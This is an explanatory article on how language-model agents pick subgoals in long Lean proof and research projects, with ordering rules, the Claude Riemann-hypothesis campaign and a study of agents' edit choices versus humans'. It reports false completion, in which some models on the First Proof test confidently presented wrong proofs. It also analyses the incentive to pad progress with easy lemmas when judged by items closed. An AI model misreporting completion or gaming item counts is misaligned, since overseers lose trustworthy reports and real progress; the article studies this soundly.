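# How language-model agents choose subgoals on long proof and research tasks

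## What it means for an agent to choose its next subgoal

A language model is a program that responds to text with text. An agent is a language model that a second program, the harness, runs in a loop. The harness gives the model a task, carries out the commands it writes, such as opening a file or running a check, then returns the results and prompts it again. On a long job, this loop can run for hours or days. The model can take into account only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. When the window fills, many harnesses shorten the record of earlier work, which engineers call compaction, and this loses some of the detail. An agent on a long job therefore depends on its files, because it may lose anything it hasn't written down.

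People now give agents tasks too long to finish in one session, such as rewriting a whole textbook in a form that a computer can check, or solving a famous open problem. The agent divides the task into subgoals, which are smaller steps such as writing a definition, proving an auxiliary theorem or running an experiment. After each one, it has to choose whether to work next on the central result, which is the theorem or finding the project exists to produce, or on one of the many smaller pieces around it. That choice determines how time and money are spent, and usually nobody is watching when the agent makes it. It is easiest to see in mathematics, because a program can check which pieces the agent has actually finished.

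### Open pieces in a formal proof

The checking program is a proof assistant; Lean and Isabelle are two of the best known. Mathematicians use the word formalization for rewriting mathematics in a language that such a program can check. The work is slow because a proof assistant takes no step on trust. Where a textbook has "clearly", the formal text may need a lemma, an auxiliary theorem with a proof of its own. Lean and Isabelle do offer one way to put a proof off, the keyword `sorry`, which stands in for a missing proof. This small Lean theorem uses it twice:

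```lean
import Mathlib

theorem exists_larger_prime (n : ℕ) : ∃ p : ℕ, p.Prime ∧ n < p := by
  -- some prime p divides n! + 1
  obtain ⟨p, hp, hdvd⟩ : ∃ p : ℕ, p.Prime ∧ p ∣ n.factorial + 1 := by
    sorry
  -- that prime is larger than n
  have hlarge : n < p := by
    sorry
  exact ⟨p, hp, hlarge⟩
```

The theorem is that for every whole number n there is a prime p larger than n. `n.factorial`, or n!, is the product of the numbers from 1 to n. Lean accepts the file with a warning, and later proofs can use the theorem as if it were complete. Two parts are still unproved, one under each comment.

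A dependency graph shows which definitions and theorems use which others. For this theorem six nodes are enough, with each arrow running from an item to one that uses it:

```
D1 prime number ---+---> L1 every number above 1 has a prime divisor ---+
                   |                                                    |
                   +---> L3 a prime that divides n! + 1 exceeds n ------+---> T theorem
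                         ^
                         |
D2 factorial ----------> L2 every number from 1 to n divides n!
```

The arrows constrain the finished proof much more than the order of work. Since `sorry` lets a proof depend on a result that has not been proved yet, an agent can start with L2, which is short, or write the proof of T first to check whether L1 and L3 suffice. The agent almost always has several legitimate next steps.

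Large projects have the same shape with far more nodes. Lean users call the map of such a project a blueprint. The prime number theorem, which describes how primes thin out among larger numbers, has one. In the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026), the mathematician Alex Kontorovich, who designed that blueprint, recalls software engineers with a few hours at the weekend volunteering to solve single goals from it. Formalizing a textbook starts with hundreds of definitions and theorems. Each formal proof then requires lemmas that the book left out, and each of those may begin as a `sorry`, so a count in the thousands is not unusual. International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* relays a count of about 175,000 source files for a much larger project, a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis released in November 2026.

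### The selection loop

The agent follows roughly the same loop in every project, and a human, the harness and the model each influence it.

| Step | What the agent does | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Read | Opens files, logs and error messages to see what stands and what is missing | The harness, over what enters the context window by default; the model, over what else to open |
| Form candidates | Lists pieces it could take up | The model, unless a human has supplied a blueprint or a target list (results fixed in advance, by which people will judge the project) |
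| Pick | Takes one, or hands several to other agents | Usually the model; a human message or a rule in the harness can override it |
| Work | Tries proofs, runs programs, searches the literature | The model, within the harness's limits on time and output |
| Close | Finishes, splits, postpones or abandons the piece | A proof assistant, where there is one, on whether a proof is complete; the model on the rest |
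| Record | Writes down what it did and what failed | The model, though the harness may require a log or compact the record |

One campaign left an unusually full record of this loop. Jarred Sumner, an Anthropic staff member who is not a mathematician, told the company's model Claude to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis. This 1859 conjecture says that the zeros of a certain function that govern how the primes are distributed all lie on one vertical line. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that an unreleased research version of Claude had failed to prove the hypothesis but had raised the share of zeros proven to lie on the line from 41.6% to 67.2%. Two of the company's mathematicians examined the proof of this partial result, and a Lean version passed the standard checking tool. Anthropic's *How the two-thirds argument was found* describes the campaign decision by decision. Claude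 wrote it from its own logs and no human edited it, so it is better evidence for the order of events than for the quality of the ideas.

One instance of Claude, the coordinator, ran everything in a single fifty-four-hour conversation. It did almost no mathematics itself, instead delegating to about sixty sub-agents, separate instances that each saw only a written brief and the files they were told to read.

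The coordinator began with a ledger of 106 ideas from an earlier session. It classified each one as a known theorem restated, an equivalent of the hypothesis, a finite numerical check, or a near-tautology. It told Sumner that none was a partial proof, and from then on used the ledger as a list of things not to repeat. From its own reading of the project, it thought nothing was worth pursuing. Sumner pressed it to try anyway, and within half an hour it had started thirteen approaches. Every approach that ran either reached a dead end or reduced the hypothesis to something at least as hard.

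Sumner then asked what steps would bring a proof closer. The coordinator answered with a ladder of six rungs, ordered by difficulty "from 'doable' to 'the thing itself'", starting with a program that screens out hopeless ideas and ending with the hypothesis. It predicted that the lower rungs could return theorems or tools, and it considered the top ones a moonshot. Sumner set the ordering aside and replied, "Let's do all rungs now." An agent that can launch dozens of others can pursue many subgoals at once, but it still has to decide what goes into each brief.

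The later steps of the loop were messier. One sub-agent, near the top of the ladder, found that the object it had to construct lacked the positivity that a proof would need. The coordinator reported this and did nothing about it for twelve hours. When Sumner asked for more ideas, it proposed seven and launched four. One of the four tried to make use of the obstruction, on the idea that the number of "negative directions" in a related object might bound the number of zeros off the line. The sub-agent given this brief found that the number of negative directions was always zero, which made the route useless. Without asking anyone, it dropped that subgoal and chose another, which was to bound the positive directions from below. This led it to a proof that at least half the zeros lie on the line.

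For the next advance, from a half to two thirds, the coordinator split the problem in two and gave each part to an agent. It also steered one agent towards a method that later turned out not to work. That agent ignored the suggestion and wrote down the key inequality, but an infrastructure error stopped its run four minutes later. The coordinator read the agent's files, checked the five-line proof and resumed the run. In its ledger, it described the result as a candidate that only other instances of Claude had refereed and that "needs a human expert".

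According to Anthropic's announcement, Sumner left the mathematical choices to the model. The longer account only partly supports this. Three of the thirteen opening fronts developed from ideas he suggested, and he wrote "Push it to 2/3", although the coordinator had guessed three minutes earlier that he would. The account calls the human's part "thin in content and decisive in direction", which seems fair. It also corrects two places where the coordinator credited a step to the wrong agent, so the logs are a better first source than an agent's own summary for finding out which agent chose what.

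### Unable, never tried, or wrongly reported as done

Suppose an agent stops work and the central theorem still ends in `sorry`. The agent may have tried hard and failed (inability), or it may never have made a serious attempt because it was always busy with something else (non-selection). A reader can't tell which happened from the file alone, and also needs a log of attempts and some judgement of how much effort counts as serious for a theorem of that difficulty.

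A count of failed attempts can overstate an agent's inability. The August account lists thirty launches as attempts on the hypothesis that ended "refuted, closed or unused". Two of them, with briefs on two of the best-known lines of attack, never ran because Sumner interrupted them two minutes after launch. Counting all thirty as failures treats those two cancellations as evidence of inability. An agent may also skip a theorem because it wrongly expects to fail, which does not show that it would fail. Anthropic says encouragement seems to have helped Claude get past an initial scepticism about making progress.

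The third case is false completion, in which the agent reports that it has proved a theorem when it has not. This does not require any intent to deceive, since the agent may have missed an error in a long argument. First Proof, a test from February 2026, consisted of ten unpublished research problems set by eleven mathematicians. According to The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI*, the organizers found that systems including GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Deep Think, both since replaced by newer models, confidently produced proofs of all ten, two of which were correct. An agent that cannot solve a problem can instead say so. The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math breakthrough might also mean AI is getting better* reports that in July 2025 an experimental OpenAI model responded "no answer" to the hardest problem of that year's International Mathematical Olympiad.

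A proof assistant limits this but doesn't prevent it, because it checks the proof of whatever statement the file contains. In the Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive*, users discussing dubious proofs typically tell the submitter that they changed the theorem statement or are assuming extra axioms. The remedy is to have someone else write the statement beforehand. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, did this for the Riemann hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library, more than a year before anyone had a proof to compare with it. A tool called comparator automates such checks, and Lean FRO's *Lean AI formalization leaderboard* uses it on every submission.

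### What systems can do as of December 2026

AI systems now settle problems that had defeated specialists for decades. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) describes how an unreleased OpenAI model found a counterexample in May 2026 to the unit distance conjecture, which Paul Erdős made in 1946. In September, OpenAI claimed a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Clay Mathematics Institute's seven $1 million Millennium Prize Problems. On 6 October, it published 722 manuscripts, grouped into 372 families of results, after posing about 4,000 problems to the model. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) notes that only 127 of the solved problems came with formal code and that OpenAI has not disclosed which problems the model failed on. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s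 AI solving problems* reports that the company withdrew three manuscripts over a sign error a day after the release and has revised fourteen others. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had developed with an internal version of Claude. The proof consists of about 17 million lines of Lean and has no conventional paper.

That last claim has held up so far. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that on 21 November the Lean FRO (the organization behind Lean) and the Mathlib Initiative certified both the statement and the proof, after two independent tools had matched the theorem to Mathlib's version. Bloomberg's *Anthropic researcher claims AI helped solve 150-year-old Riemann hypothesis*, by Eisenstadt and Metz, reports that Andrew Sutherland of MIT ran the check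 on his own computer and said he had seen at least three other verifications. But the proof is not yet understood, and as of early December no journal had published a complete human-readable account and the Clay Institute had not decided about the prize. Datta's *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle* (2026) reports that one team has compressed the code to about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original. If that is right, either a great many of Claude's subgoals were unnecessary or its proofs of the necessary ones were very long-winded, but we can't tell which from the figure alone.

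### Fixed targets and free choice

In the headline cases, people chose the target. Alpöge says the Riemann hypothesis has been "the sacred object in mathematics" for him since childhood, according to Engadget's *Anthropic employee claims to have proven the most famous math problem*. In his own note, excerpted in Freedom Bunker's *Did Claude Just Solve Math's Most Famous Problem?* (2026), he describes steering the work towards the right setting before Claude supplied the decisive step. OpenAI says it set its model on the Millennium problems only after hearing that Anthropic had solved at least one, according to Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*. OpenAI also posed the 4,000 problems. The company told Scientific American that nearly every October paper came from a single prompt to a single agent, though in Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results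 on major math problems*, Sutherland advises treating such claims as unverified until others can run the model. As quoted in thezvi's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), the prompt included the statement that even for an open problem "the intention is that you should resolve it".

An agent with a fixed target like these still chooses its lemmas, and can choose them badly, but it succeeds only if it proves one particular theorem, and anyone can see whether it has. Formalizing a textbook, as some projects do in Isabelle and in Megalodon, a smaller proof assistant, is a free-choice task, and so is an open-ended research programme. In a textbook project, hundreds of different pieces count as progress, and an agent can finish many of them without working on a chapter's main theorem. Some people who set free-choice tasks write the prompt with this in mind. When Anthropic had Claude search for weaknesses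 in cryptographic systems, one prompt included the words "we are not looking for low hanging fruit" (reproduced in Willison 2026).

A task can also switch between a fixed target and an open-ended search while agents are working on it. Sumner's request in August named a single theorem. Once that theorem proved out of reach, the coordinator was free to look for anything of value nearby. It found a real advance on a neighbouring question, but according to Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem*, this brought the hypothesis itself no closer to a solution. Sumner then asked for two thirds, which gave the agents a fixed target again.

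## When easy subgoals should come first and when they should not

In the August campaign on the Riemann hypothesis, Claude's coordinator ranked its subgoals from easiest to hardest, and Jarred Sumner told it to start all of them at once. An agent with a smaller budget has to pick an order. In simple models of a project, a short calculation gives the best order, which depends mostly on how a failed subgoal affects the rest of the project.

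In a simple model, each subgoal has its own working time c, in hours, and its own chance of success p. The agent tries each subgoal once, and success at one doesn't change the chance of success at another. This independence is rarely realistic in mathematics, where lemmas exist to make other proofs easier, but assuming it makes the effect of order easy to see.

### Ordering rules for independent subgoals

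Suppose a project needs every one of its subgoals and the agent abandons it at the first failure. The agent pays for the first subgoal in any case, for the second only if the first succeeds, and so on:

```
expected cost = c1 + p1·c2 + p1·p2·c3 + ...
```

Now take two neighbours in the order, a and b, and swap them. Nothing before them changes. Nothing after them changes either, because the agent gets past the pair with probability pa·pb in both orders. Only the expected cost of the pair itself differs:

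```
a first:  ca + pa·cb
b first:  cb + pb·ca

a first is cheaper when  ca/(1 − pa) < cb/(1 − pb)
```

The agent minimizes its expected hours by attempting subgoals in ascending order of c/(1 − p), where c is the hours a subgoal takes and p is its chance of success. If an order isn't ascending, swapping some neighbouring pair would reduce the expected hours. Since (1 − p)/c is the chance of failure per hour of work, the agent should start with the subgoal that has the highest chance per hour of showing that the project will fail.

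The rule changes if any one subgoal is enough, as when an agent has several possible routes to the same theorem. *Time-critical testing and search problems* (2021) gives the medical example of a patient who needs only one treatment that works. The agent stops at the first success, so it tries the second route with probability 1 − p1, and the same swap argument puts the routes in ascending order of c/p. A high chance of success is therefore a reason to try a route early, even though it is a reason to delay a subgoal when the project needs all of them.

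Some projects have no stopping point, and each finished piece adds its own value v. Suppose each piece takes c hours and succeeds with probability p. Doing a before b brings a's expected value, pa·va, forward by cb hours and delays b's by ca hours, so the agent collects value soonest by working through the list from highest pv/c to lowest.

These rules are decades older than AI agents. Ünlüyurt (2025), in *Sequential testing problem*, credits the c/(1 − p) and c/p rules to a 1972 paper by Butterworth on testing systems for faults. The value rule is known in scheduling as weighted shortest processing time. Kumar, Sarma and Sekhar, in *The Least Cost Testing Sequence Problem*, treat testing that stops at the first failure as a special case of it. In search theory, Kadane and Simon, in *Optimal Detection Search* (technical report, March 1975), cite work on such problems going back to Bellman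 in 1957. They prove by exchanging neighbours that the same index determines the search order both when exactly one of several boxes holds an object and when each box has its own independent chance of holding one.

Their treatment also covers repeated attempts at the same method, which is closer to what agents do. Suppose an agent gives a 60% chance that a proof goes by induction and 40% that it goes by contradiction, and one attempt at the right method finds the proof half the time. The first attempt at induction then has a 30% chance of success. The chance that it fails and a second attempt at induction succeeds is only 15%, while a first attempt at contradiction has a 20% chance. If all attempts take the same amount of work, the agent should switch after one failure and come back to induction later. Switching can add work, for instance when the agent has to undo changes to its files. Barnett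 and Cohen (1983), in *A Wrinkle on Satisficing Search Problems*, found an algorithm for the best order in that case that is no slower, in order of magnitude, than one that ignores the work of undoing.

### A central theorem and ten lemmas

Consider a project that needs proofs of a central theorem and ten lemmas. The theorem takes 20 hours to attempt and has a 30% chance of success, and each lemma takes 1 hour. The subgoal with the lowest c/(1 − p), its hours divided by its chance of failure, should come first. For the theorem, this ratio is 20/0.7, or about 28.6. If each lemma has a 99% chance of success, its ratio is 1/0.01, or 100, so the theorem should come first. If each has a 95% chance, its ratio is 1/0.05, or 20, so the lemmas should come first.

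| Chance of success for each lemma | Expected cost, theorem first | Expected cost, lemmas first | Chance that the whole project succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 22.9 hours | 27.6 hours | 27% |
| 95% | 22.4 hours | 20.0 hours | 18% |
| 90% | 22.0 hours | 13.5 hours | 10% |

The order doesn't affect the last column or the time a successful project takes, which is 30 hours either way. All of the time saved comes from finding out sooner that a project will fail.

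The two orders break even when each lemma has a 96.5% chance of success. To choose correctly, an agent would have to know whether its lemmas fail one time in twenty or one time in a hundred, and it seems doubtful that any agent can estimate its own chances that finely. The model also overstates the risk of a failed lemma, because an agent that fails to prove one can often find another that does the same job. The formula should instead use the chance of a failure that no replacement can repair. For a routine lemma this is probably very small, which favours starting with the theorem.

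Counting finished items instead favors starting with the lemmas. If every item scores one point, a lemma with a 99% chance earns 0.99 points an hour and the theorem earns 0.3/20, or 0.015, so the theorem would have to be worth 66 points to match a lemma. In the first row of the table, an agent that does the lemmas first finishes 9.7 items on average before the project ends, against 3.1 for one that starts with the theorem. It looks three times as productive, but it takes nearly five hours longer for the same chance of finishing the project. An agent trained or judged by the number of items it closes therefore has a reason to do the lemmas first even when that order takes longer.

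Both orders in the table also treat the theorem as a single block, but the agent can often split it. Finding the difficult part can save much more time than ordering the original pieces well. Suppose all the risk in the theorem is in one step that takes 2 hours to test, and the other 18 hours of work are routine. The agent should then test that step first, prove the lemmas if it works, and write up the rest of the theorem last. If each lemma has a 99% chance of being proved, this cuts the expected time from 22.9 hours to 9.8. The risky step also comes first if each lemma has only a 95% chance, so the agent no longer needs a precise estimate of that chance.

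Some easy pieces have to come first because other pieces depend on them. An agent can postpone a proof with `sorry`, but it can't state a theorem properly until it has the definitions that the statement uses. Kadane and Simon's method handles such constraints by grouping a piece with whatever must precede it and ranking the group as a whole. A definition that takes 2 hours and is certain to succeed would come last on its own, because it can't reveal a failure. Grouped with the 20-hour theorem, it has a ratio of 22/0.7, about 31.4, which puts the pair ahead of the 99% lemmas, so the agent should write the definition first and then go to the theorem.

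### When one result changes the odds of another

Now suppose the lemmas help with the theorem, so that it has a 30% chance if the agent attempts it cold and a 60% chance once all ten lemmas are available. If each lemma has a 99% chance of being proved, doing the lemmas first still takes 27.6 hours on average, but the chance of finishing the project rises to 54%. Over many such projects, that order takes about 51 hours per success, compared with 84 for doing the theorem first. Lemmas first would take fewer hours per success even if the lemmas raised the theorem's chance only from 30% to 37%. This is a serious objection to applying the independent rule to mathematics, since one expects a well-chosen lemma to help at least that much.

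But the lemma has to be one the proof needs. If only three of the ten are needed, an agent that proves all ten wastes seven hours. An attempt at the theorem, even a failed one, can show which three. A quick way to make that attempt is to draft the main proof first, with every lemma left as `sorry`. Any lemma the draft doesn't use can wait. If the draft takes 2 hours and the needed lemmas take 3, the preparation takes 5 hours instead of 10. The draft can still rest on a false lemma, so the agent should next test the one it doubts most.

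No simple formula gives the best order when outcomes can depend on each other in arbitrary ways. Ünlüyurt reports that finding this order is NP-complete, which means that no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. An approximate method guarantees an order that takes at most four times as much effort as the best one. Constraints on which piece must precede which also make the problem harder. Garey gave an efficient method in 1973 for constraints that branch like a tree, but arbitrary constraints make the problem NP-complete even when outcomes are independent. The closest case in the review to a research programme is a project that pays off only when all of its tasks succeed, with payments discounted over time. Scheduling such a project is also computationally hard.

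Proof search combines the two situations from the ordering rules, because the agent needs only one route to the theorem but every lemma on that route. Orponen and Greiner (1990) note that the best strategy for searching such structures is hard to compute even when every step is certain to succeed. An agent that picks its next subgoal by rough judgement therefore has no easy exact method to use instead.

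### Splitting a theorem into lemmas

The ordering rules apply to an existing list of subgoals, but an agent usually has to write that list itself. Baba, Liu and colleagues (2026) derived how much a good list can save in *Prover Agent*. Their system combines a small language model that reasons in ordinary language, another that writes Lean proofs, and Lean's error messages.

The analysis considers a theorem with m steps, where a single attempt gets each step right with probability p. It assumes that steps succeed or fail independently within an attempt, and that the model is more likely to combine steps into a larger result when it already has their proofs. A direct proof has to get all m steps right in one attempt, so the number of attempts needed grows like (1/p)^m. If the agent proves lemmas separately, it can keep each one while it works on the next. The number of attempts then grows like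 (1/p)^s, where s is the number of steps in the largest lemma, or in the part that no lemma covers if that is larger.

If a proof has six steps and each succeeds with probability p = 0.5, proving it directly takes 64 attempts on average. Splitting it into three lemmas of two steps each takes 4 attempts per lemma, or 12 in total, plus the attempts needed to combine them. Splitting it into lemmas of four, one and one steps takes 16 + 2 + 2 = 20 attempts, plus the same final stage. The longest lemma accounts for most of that total because expected attempts multiply with each step within a lemma but add across lemmas. This is why Baba and colleagues find that lemmas of equal difficulty are best. When p differs between steps, the best split gives the lemmas equal chances of success, whatever their lengths.

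Splitting an easy theorem into lemmas wastes attempts. At p = 0.9, the direct proof takes 1.9 attempts on average, while the three lemmas take 3.7 before any assembly. Baba and colleagues state a theorem that lemmas don't increase the expected number of trials when p is below some threshold. They count the trials needed to prove each lemma with a chosen level of certainty, and that count grows without limit as the level approaches 100%. As worded, the theorem needs one threshold to hold for every level, but no positive threshold can. A usable threshold has to depend on how much risk of a missing lemma the agent accepts. The general point that splitting helps on hard theorems still holds.

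The model's estimate of the gain is also too high, because in the model the agent starts from scratch after each failed direct attempt. The actual system repairs the failed proof with the fewest Lean errors, and most agents that work in files keep whatever already compiles.

The advice to make pieces equally hard doesn't conflict with testing a single risky step first, because the two address different kinds of failure. In the analysis by Baba and colleagues, every piece will succeed if the agent tries often enough, so only the number of attempts matters. Testing the risky step first is useful when that step may be impossible and the agent would then give up the project.

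A lemma can also help without being part of the proof. To show that n² + an is even whenever a is odd, one might try a = 1 and a = 3 first, which could suggest the general argument even if neither case appears in it. Baba and colleagues model this as uncertainty about the right proof strategy. They derive a lower bound on the chance that the next attempt at the theorem succeeds:

```
chance of success ≥ r · exp(−H + I)
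```

Here r is the model's success rate under the least favourable strategy, H is the entropy of its initial guess (which measures how undecided it is between strategies), and I is the information the lemmas supply about which strategy is right. With eight equally likely strategies and no lemmas, the bound is r/8. Each bit of information, enough to rule out half of the remaining strategies, doubles the bound.

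Very easy lemmas do badly by this measure. If the agent learns only whether a lemma succeeded, one with a 99% chance of success can supply at most 0.08 bits on average, which raises the bound by about 6%, while one with an even chance can supply a full bit. This limit doesn't count any useful ideas the agent may find in the proof of an easy lemma. Still, the agent learns little about how to prove the theorem from a long run of successes it could have predicted.

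The order of work in Prover Agent is consistent with this. On MiniF2F, a benchmark of competition problems in Lean, the system first makes up to 100 attempts at the theorem itself. It proposes three lemmas only if all of these fail, then makes up to 20 attempts at each lemma and another 100 at the theorem, using whichever lemmas it has proved. It solved 88.1% of the problems with models of about 8 billion parameters, very small by current standards. But competition problems are short, and an agent formalizing a whole textbook can't make 100 attempts at every theorem before it looks for lemmas.

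### Lemmas that a project uses many times

A lemma is worth more if several proofs need it. Logicians call proving a lemma and then using it a "cut", and in principle you can always eliminate a cut by repeating the lemma's proof wherever the argument uses it. *Don't Eliminate Cut* (Sonoda, Akiyama and Uezato, 2026) gives a small Lean example in which a chain of seven implications leads from A to B and the target needs B in four places. Proving B as a lemma means the proof contains the chain once instead of four times. If the target doubles the number of uses at each of r levels, the proof without the lemma contains the chain 2^r times.

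Their main theorem extends this to the data that a prover needs for training. They compare a model that learns only from fully expanded proofs with one that learns to propose lemmas and prove them separately. For proofs D levels deep, the ratio of the data requirements is at least of the order

```
(Λ/λ)^(D/(κγ))
```

where Λ and λ are the factors by which the number of decisions grows per level without and with reuse. The exponent γ describes how fast errors shrink with more data, and κ (which they write as p) how clearly the right moves stand out from the wrong ones. For Λ/λ = 2, D = 5 and κγ = 0.5, the model without lemmas would need about a thousand times as much data.

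This result depends on strong assumptions. The prover must choose from finite lists of candidate moves that contain the right ones, near-ties between good and bad moves must be rare, and training must recover the lemma structure from the expanded proofs reasonably well. Most importantly, Sonoda and colleagues assume that expansion makes the proofs exponentially longer, which leads to the exponential gap in data. They also compare the amounts of data sufficient to guarantee a success rate, and a model may do better than its guarantee. The result explains why a system should be able to propose reusable lemmas, but it doesn't establish that an agent should prove them before attempting the main theorem.

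A lemma that takes 3 hours to prove and saves 2 hours in each of five later proofs is worth proving early, even if it isn't interesting in itself. If it would save 2 hours in only one proof, the agent loses an hour by proving it. The agent needs some idea of the later proofs to tell which case applies, which is another reason to draft them before filling in the lemmas.

*Why Agentic Theorem Prover Works* (Sonoda, Akiyama and Uezato, 2026) gives a general account of why subgoals help. It models a prover that always takes the step it rates most promising. If the ratings are off by at most ε, the prover's success rate falls short of the best possible by at most 2ε times the average number of steps it takes before it finishes or runs out of budget. With ε = 0.001, the shortfall is at most 20 percentage points when runs average 100 steps, and at most 4 points when they average 20. Good subgoals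 help by shortening the run, while an easy lemma that the main proof never uses only lengthens it. Sonoda and colleagues acknowledge that real systems backtrack, repair proofs and run several agents together, none of which their model includes, so the bound is more useful for explaining why subgoals help than for predicting a real system's success rate.

### Mistake or sound planning

Order affects the total time only if the agent might stop before finishing everything. If it retries each subgoal until it succeeds, the expected time in the example with 99% lemmas is 20/0.3 + 10/0.99, or about 77 hours, in any order. A textbook project with plenty of budget is fairly close to this. The book contains proofs of its theorems, so an agent that starts with the easy ones may lose very little. For an open problem, nobody knows whether the central step is possible, and months of preparation may be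 worthless if it isn't.

A fixed budget makes it riskier to do easy subgoals first, even in the textbook case. Suppose an agent has 25 hours, the theorem takes 20, and each of ten lemmas takes one. If the agent starts with the lemmas, it can report ten finished items but has only 15 hours left, too few for a full attempt at the theorem. If it starts with the theorem, it has time for only five lemmas, but it will know after 20 hours whether the main argument works.

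An agent should do easy subgoals first when they can change what it does next or what it can prove. These include quick checks that might show the whole project can't work, definitions needed to state the theorem, and lemmas that a draft of the main proof actually uses. They also include short alternative routes. By the c/p rule, a 1-hour route to the 20-hour theorem should go first if it has more than a 1.5% chance of working. Starting with easy subgoals is a mistake when they are almost certain to succeed, they wouldn't help the main proof, and the central result is still in doubt. An outsider often can't tell which case applies from the order of work alone. Ten lemmas followed by a theorem could be good preparation or avoidance, depending on whether the agent had any evidence that the theorem needed them.

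## What agents work on when the choice is left to them

A single project rarely shows whether an agent chose easy subgoals to prepare for harder work or to avoid it. Seeing many choices by the same agent helps, as does a record of what people did with the same files. Most theorem-proving tests provide neither, because the people who build them choose the subgoals.

*SorryDB* (Letson, Sarra and colleagues, 2026) turns 5,663 open `sorry`s from 78 Lean projects into separate tasks, in each of which an agent must fill one given gap in a proof. On a sample of 1,000, the best single system, an agent built on Gemini Flash 3, filled 30.3% of the gaps, and all the systems together filled 35.7%. These results measure how well agents fill the gaps they are given, not how they would choose among them, and the scoring rules exclude much of what a good collaborator might do about a gap. The checker rejects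 a solution that adds a lemma or changes the goal of any other gap. An agent that noticed a false statement and corrected it would fail the task. The benchmark also leaves out missing definitions, because a program can't judge whether a definition is the right one. Every gap counts equally, so a classroom exercise adds as much to an agent's score as the gap on which a project's main theorem depends.

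### Nine human projects, replayed

In *Autonomous AI Agents Systematically Diverge From Human Preferences in Proof Formalization*, Gyevnár and DeDeo (2026) let agents choose what to work on. They used nine public Lean projects, including the formalizations of Fermat's Last Theorem and of sphere packing in eight dimensions. The projects' histories contain more than 6,000 commits (saved sets of changes). For each commit, except those that only merged separate lines of work or touched no Lean file, they restored the files to their state just before the human's change and had an agent make a change instead. The agent could look up the project's earlier history but not its later history. In the prompt, they named the problem, told the agent to "take the next step in advancing this project", and asked for a short summary afterwards. They set no limit on time or cost.

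The agents were Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2, each in its maker's coding harness. Stronger models have since replaced all three. The method, which Gyevnár and DeDeo call simulated collaboration, compares a human's change to a set of files with an agent's change to the same files. It counts a named definition, lemma or theorem as modified if its statement or proof has changed, whether or not the new proof is correct. This suits a study of choice because an agent that tries and fails to prove a hard theorem has still chosen to work on it.

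| | Humans | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Items added | 10,618 | 4,640 | 1,974 | 2,056 |
| Items modified | 6,975 | 6,178 | 4,876 | 1,394 |
| Items removed | 4,913 | 408 | 618 | 57 |
| Median characters changed in a modified item | 20 | 150 | 84 | 103 |
| Modifications to items containing a `sorry` | 19% | 92% | 80% | 59% |
| Edits with no link to another edit in the same commit | 38% | 77% | 69% | 82% |

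The difference in the `sorry` row is very large. Claude's modifications covered about a tenth of the available items with a gap marked by `sorry`, which implies that only around 5% of all items had one. People therefore chose such items about four times as often as a random pick would, and Claude about twenty times as often. These percentages cover only changes to existing items. They exclude additions, which made up 47% of the human edits and 59% of GPT-5.2's, although a new lemma can be the most useful step towards filling a gap.

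Some of the other differences are probably smaller than they look. Renaming an item or moving it to another file counts as one removal and one addition, so some of the humans' extra removals are just renames or moves. A person may save after every small correction, while an agent's whole session counts as a single commit, which makes the agents' edits look bigger. An agent that changes only one item per session makes an isolated edit by definition.

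The distance between edits and gaps is better evidence, because it depends less on how often people save. The largest share of human edits fell two steps away from a `sorry` in the dependency graph, but the share of agent edits dropped steeply outside the item marked `sorry`. People seem to have worked on the material surrounding a gap, perhaps restating a lemma to make the missing proof easier, while the agents worked directly on the gap.

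### The pull of a `sorry` with other features held equal

Items with a `sorry` may also differ from the rest in length or position, so Gyevnár and DeDeo used a logistic regression to separate these influences. For each item, the model predicts the chance p that a given actor modifies it:

```
log(p / (1 − p)) = a + b1·sorry + b2·changed + b3·size
                     + b4·S + b5·B
                     + b6·L + b7·L² + b8·R + b9·R²
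```

The term `sorry` is 1 if the item contains a `sorry`, and `changed` is 1 if someone has modified the item before. Otherwise, each is 0. The other variables are ranks between 0 and 1 among the items in the same project at the same moment. S ranks how surprising the statement is, B how surprising the proof is, L how far the item is from the bottom of the dependency graph, and R how far it is from the main theorems. The squared terms let the chance that an item is worked on fall and then rise again along the graph. The model has separate coefficients for humans and for each agent, and it also allows for differences between projects and commits.

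A coefficient b multiplies the odds p/(1 − p) by e^b when its term goes from 0 to 1 and everything else stays the same. The published coefficients give these factors:

| Feature of the item | Humans | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contains a `sorry` | 7 | 680 | 155 | 40 |
| Someone has modified it before | 7.0 | 3.3 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Longest rather than shortest | 9.1 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.7 |
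| Most rather than least surprising statement | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Most rather than least surprising proof | 1.7 | 4.8 | 4.0 | 2.9 |

The agents differed a lot from one another. The presence of a `sorry` had 17 times as large an effect on Claude's odds of choosing an item as on GPT-5.2's. People were much more inclined than any agent to return to long items and items with a history of changes. In a mature project, the long items are often proofs that took a lot of effort, so this is some evidence that the agents avoided the parts of the project where most of the mathematical work was happening.

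A few visible features are almost enough to predict which items Claude will modify. Given one item that Claude modified and one that it didn't, a predictive model using only those features ranks the modified one higher 97% of the time. The figure is about 90% for Gemini, 80% for GPT-5.2, and 74% for people. Human choices evidently depend more on things the predictive model leaves out, such as plans for the project or knowledge of what a colleague is about to do.

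### The two ends of the dependency graph

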